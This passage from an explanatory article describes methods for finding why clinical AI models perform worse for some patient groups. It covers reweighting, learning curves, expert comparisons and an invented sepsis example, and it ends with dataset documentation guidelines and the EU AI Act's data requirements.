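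Ladhania and colleagues conclude that patients' characteristics explain much of the gap, perhaps 30% to 45% of it, judging by the figures. The remaining gap may have lost statistical significance partly because matching leaves fewer patients. With one match, the interval for White patients ran from 0.83 to 0.94. Black patients in the study varied more in their predicted risk, which makes them easier to rank. A higher AUROC in such a group doesn't mean the model would do better on two patients otherwise alike.

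Instead of discarding patients who have no match, a team can give patients different weights. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, weight the whole population so that it resembles one group in a chosen characteristic, and then calculate

$$T_g = Q_g - Q_{\text{weighted}}$$

where $Q_g$ is the model's performance in group $g$ and $Q_{\text{weighted}}$ is its performance in the weighted population. If $T_g$ is zero, the chosen characteristic accounts for the difference.

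For example, suppose a model is 95% accurate for low-risk patients and 70% accurate for high-risk patients, whatever their group. If 80% of group A but only 50% of group B is low-risk, the model is 90% accurate in A and 82.5% in B. Weighting everyone to an even mix of low-risk and high-risk patients also gives 82.5%, so $T_B$ is zero.

Such gaps are normal. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently in groups whose patients differ. In the cases they analysed, true and false positive rates were automatically equal only when the disease looked the same in both groups, even if it was more common in one, and the model didn't use the patient's group.

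But a $T_g$ of zero doesn't rule out a problem with the model. In the example, the model may be only 70% accurate for high-risk patients because the training data contained too few of them. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish poor fit from a real difference in difficulty. They tested it on simulated data, where it mostly behaved as the theory predicted, and on two tasks from the US census, where nobody knows the true causes. They did not test it on medical data.

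Matching on severity can also hide the effects of unequal care, for example when patients in group B arrive sicker because they waited longer for an appointment. The team can match only on what it has recorded, and the usual labels omitted chest drains, which seem to explain the sex gap in detecting pneumothorax. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, the true positive rate for an enlarged heart was 12 percentage points higher on X-rays taken from back to front, so the view is worth recording too.

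Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, deliberately recreated the chest drain problem. They selected chest X-rays so that patients with a pacemaker usually had pleural effusion and patients without one usually did not. The pattern held for 95% of images from one sex and 80% from the other. A model that used only pacemakers to predict effusion would be 15 percentage points more accurate for the first sex, even though effusion was no harder to see in the second.

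Experiments on four datasets of images and text tested four methods of reducing bias with many ways of dividing the data into groups. Some divisions helped a lot, while others gave worse results than ordinary training. A gap between men and women is therefore not enough reason to rebalance the data by sex, because balancing a different characteristic is sometimes the best way to help one sex.

### Plot error against training size

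The team can draw a learning curve by training the model several times on each of several amounts of data, such as an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of it, and plotting each group's error. If group B's error is still falling when the model is trained on all the data, more patients from B should help, either because B is underrepresented or because the disease takes many forms there. If B's error has levelled off above group A's, the inputs may contain too little information, the model may be too simple, or the labels may be wrong.

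Chen and colleagues point out that it is hard to estimate the level at which a curve will flatten, because at realistic sample sizes most of the curve's shape comes from the part that is still shrinking. The two invented curves below, $0.15 + 2n^{-0.5}$ and $0.05 + 0.632n^{-0.194}$, show the difficulty.

| Patients from group B | Error if the floor is 15% | Error if the floor is 5% |
|---|---|---|
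| 500 | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| 1,000 | 21.3% | 21.5% |
| 2,000 | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| 100,000 | 15.6% | 11.8% |

A team with 2,000 patients couldn't tell these curves apart, though one implies that more data will eventually remove most of the error and the other implies that it won't. AEquity needs a smaller sample than a full set of learning curves does, but it can't resolve this ambiguity either.

Comparing two models on the same patients is more reliable because, as Chen and colleagues note, irreducible error is the same for both and cancels out. If a more flexible model makes fewer errors in group B, at least that much of the first model's error was avoidable.

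The extra patients also need to come from the same source, since adding patients from other hospitals doesn't reliably help the group.

### Train on one group alone

The team can train one model on group B, another on the same number of patients from group A, and a third on both groups. If the B-only model does better in B than the joint model, the same signs probably mean different things in the two groups. If the joint model does better, the patients from A add useful information. If the B-only model does worse in B than the A-only model does in A, a shortage of patients relative to A can't explain the gap.

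The model trained only on B and the joint model must be trained on the same number of patients. Otherwise, a model trained on 500 patients from B may perform worse than a joint model trained on 10,000, even if B needs its own rule. This was one of the problems with the heart-failure experiments on young Black women.

The team should also repeat the test on data from another hospital, because the sex gap for pneumothorax persisted after training on women alone but reversed in a second dataset.

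### Ask experts to read the same cases

The team can have several experts read cases from both groups, using only the model's inputs, and compare their answers with an independent standard. If the experts also do worse in group B, the inputs are probably less informative there. If the experts do equally well in both groups but the model doesn't, the inputs contain the information and the model has failed to learn it.

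Experts are an imperfect benchmark because they may have seen few patients from group B during their training. They may also miss signs that a model can use, as happened when radiologists' grades missed signs related to knee pain. Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than their accuracy, because experts can agree on a wrong answer.

Parikh and colleagues used a rougher measure of difficulty. They classed a tumour as easy if two experts rated the software's outline as good and that outline closely matched the radiologists' outline, and they classed most other tumours as hard. They then gave every age group the same mix of 143 easy and 206 hard cases. The gap barely fell, from 0.040 to 0.036, so differences in the number of hard cases don't explain it.

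The study concludes that younger patients' tumours are intrinsically harder to learn. Tumours in the youngest group were 66% larger on average than in the oldest and varied more in size, which supports this. But "hard" is a broad category, and the hard cases may have been harder in younger women than in older women. The study also didn't test whether data from more young patients would close the gap. The tumours could be too varied to learn from 349 patients, or the scans could contain too little information, and these problems call for different remedies.

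### Add a missing measurement

If the evidence suggests that the inputs are less informative in one group, the team can collect a new input for some patients in every group, then train the model on those patients with and without it. If the gap narrows because results improve in group B, missing information was part of the cause.

To choose what to measure, Chen and colleagues suggest sorting patients into clusters and looking for the clusters where error rates differ most between the groups. Doctors can then consider what would distinguish ill patients from healthy ones in each of these clusters.

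The team needs to choose the patients at random. If it uses existing results from a test that doctors ordered only for patients who looked ill, the model may learn which patients the doctors were worried about. A new measurement can also be less accurate in the group it was supposed to help, as pulse oximeters can be in patients with darker skin. If adding the measurement makes no difference, the team has ruled out only that measurement.

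### A worked example with sepsis

In this invented example, a hospital's sepsis model has an AUROC of 0.84 in group A and 0.72 in group B. Group B has fewer patients in the training data, and doctors order blood cultures for them less often, so some of their sepsis cases may be missing from the records.

The team asks specialists to review the test patients and correct their labels. On the corrected labels, the same model has an AUROC of 0.84 in A and 0.74 in B, so the gap is now 0.10.

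The team then tries two repairs to the training data. It adds patients from group B until the groups are equal in size, and it has specialists correct the training labels. It trains four models (one with each repair, one with both and one with neither) and tests them all on the corrected labels.

| Training data | AUROC in A | AUROC in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
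| Balanced only | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Relabelled only | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Balanced and relabelled | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The team's estimate of how much of the gap came from a shortage of patients depends on which fix it applies first. If it balances the data first, balancing closes 0.02 of the gap and relabelling closes another 0.05. If it relabels first, relabelling closes 0.03 and balancing closes another 0.04. Balancing closes twice as much of the gap in the second case because the added patients have correct labels, whereas before relabelling the model learns the hospital's mistakes from many of them.

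Part of the improvement requires both repairs, so there is no single correct way to split the credit between them. Averaging over the two orders of repair gives 0.03 for balancing and 0.04 for relabelling, which is a reasonable split, but the full table is more useful for making a decision. A hospital that can make only one repair should relabel, and one that tries only balancing shouldn't conclude from the small gain that group sizes hardly matter.

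The remaining gap of 0.03 may have a cause other than complexity bias. Vital signs might be less informative in group B, sepsis might take more forms there, or the specialists might have missed some cases too. The gap could also be due to chance. If the test set includes 1,000 patients from group B, 100 of them with sepsis, the 95% confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.81 extends about 0.05 in each direction.

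### Methods that attribute gaps to causes

Several recent methods try to partly automate the search for the source of bias. *KAISEN* includes a diagnostic that distinguishes a model's reliance on a misleading input from labels that are often wrong for uninsured patients. It was right in all 144 simulated cases. But when Roy and colleagues set it to examine the wrong inputs, it missed the misleading input in all 48 cases that had one and gave no warning.

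The diagnostic also compares each dataset with a copy that has no planted bias, and no hospital has such a copy of its own records. The diagnostic always returns a single answer, so it couldn't have identified both of the causes that acted together in the sepsis example.

Other methods compare a model's accuracy in two populations and calculate how much of the difference comes from a different mix of patients and how much from different outcomes among patients with the same inputs. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) applied this to a model that predicts hospital readmission. The model's accuracy fell from 70% in general patients to 53% in patients with heart failure, mainly because of the different mix of patients.

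*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the idea to find which subgroups lose accuracy when a model is moved to a new setting. When a readmission model was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients, the number of emergency visits ranked highest for both parts. One possible reason is that the hospitals define this variable differently, which a team could check by asking them.

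The same study offers some indirect evidence for the method. When a model of insurance coverage was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, repairs aimed at the affected subgroups worked better than general repairs, which made results worse for other subgroups. But the test used census data and doesn't prove that the method had found the right cause.

These two-part splits don't separate all three biases, because they put complexity bias and label bias in the same part. When patients with the same inputs have different outcomes, a sign may mean something different in one group, something important may not have been measured, or doctors may label the group differently.

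*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) separates systematic error from variance, using an approach adapted from methods for checking whether psychological tests work the same way in different groups. It can handle age without dividing patients into bands. The published example uses census data. Any systematic error it finds could still come from biased labels or from a model that is too simple.

The arithmetic can also give misleading results. Economists have long used a similar split to explain differences such as pay gaps, and researchers have extended it to complex models by dividing each prediction into contributions from individual inputs. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) shows that this extension attributes differences to the wrong factor whenever the division depends on how the inputs are distributed in the population.

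For now, these methods are best for deciding what to investigate, because they have been tested only on simulated data with a known cause or on real data whose causes nobody could confirm.

### What the team needs to know about its data

Most of the checks depend on facts that a spreadsheet of patients doesn't contain. The team needs to know:

- how patients came to be in the dataset, and how many each exclusion removed;
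- who or what assigned the labels, and what information they had;
- which patients had each test, and how the dataset treats those who didn't;
- who recorded race, sex and other characteristics, and whether patients described themselves;
- which devices and settings the hospital used, and when they changed.

*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, found that few studies reported where their demographic data came from, how uncertain their results were or which cut-off they used. It also found that label bias made up a substantial share of the reported biases, but that the main types of bias-reduction method in the studies don't correct it. A team that applies a standard method without first identifying its bias may therefore be treating the wrong problem.

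The STANDING Together recommendations, which an international group published in December 2024, are voluntary guidelines for documenting and using health datasets. Under them, dataset creators should explain how they collected the data, which groups are present or missing, how they recorded people's characteristics, and what biases they know of. Developers should use this information when choosing a dataset and report how well their models work in different groups.

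Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will legally require some of these checks for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Developers will have to document where their data came from and what they assume the data measure, which applies directly to proxy labels such as cost. They will also have to look for biases and gaps, and make sure the data are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Most of these checks need sensitive information such as ethnicity, which the Act lets developers process under strict conditions to detect and correct bias.

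The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2, 2028 at the latest, so developers should check the current text of the law for the date.
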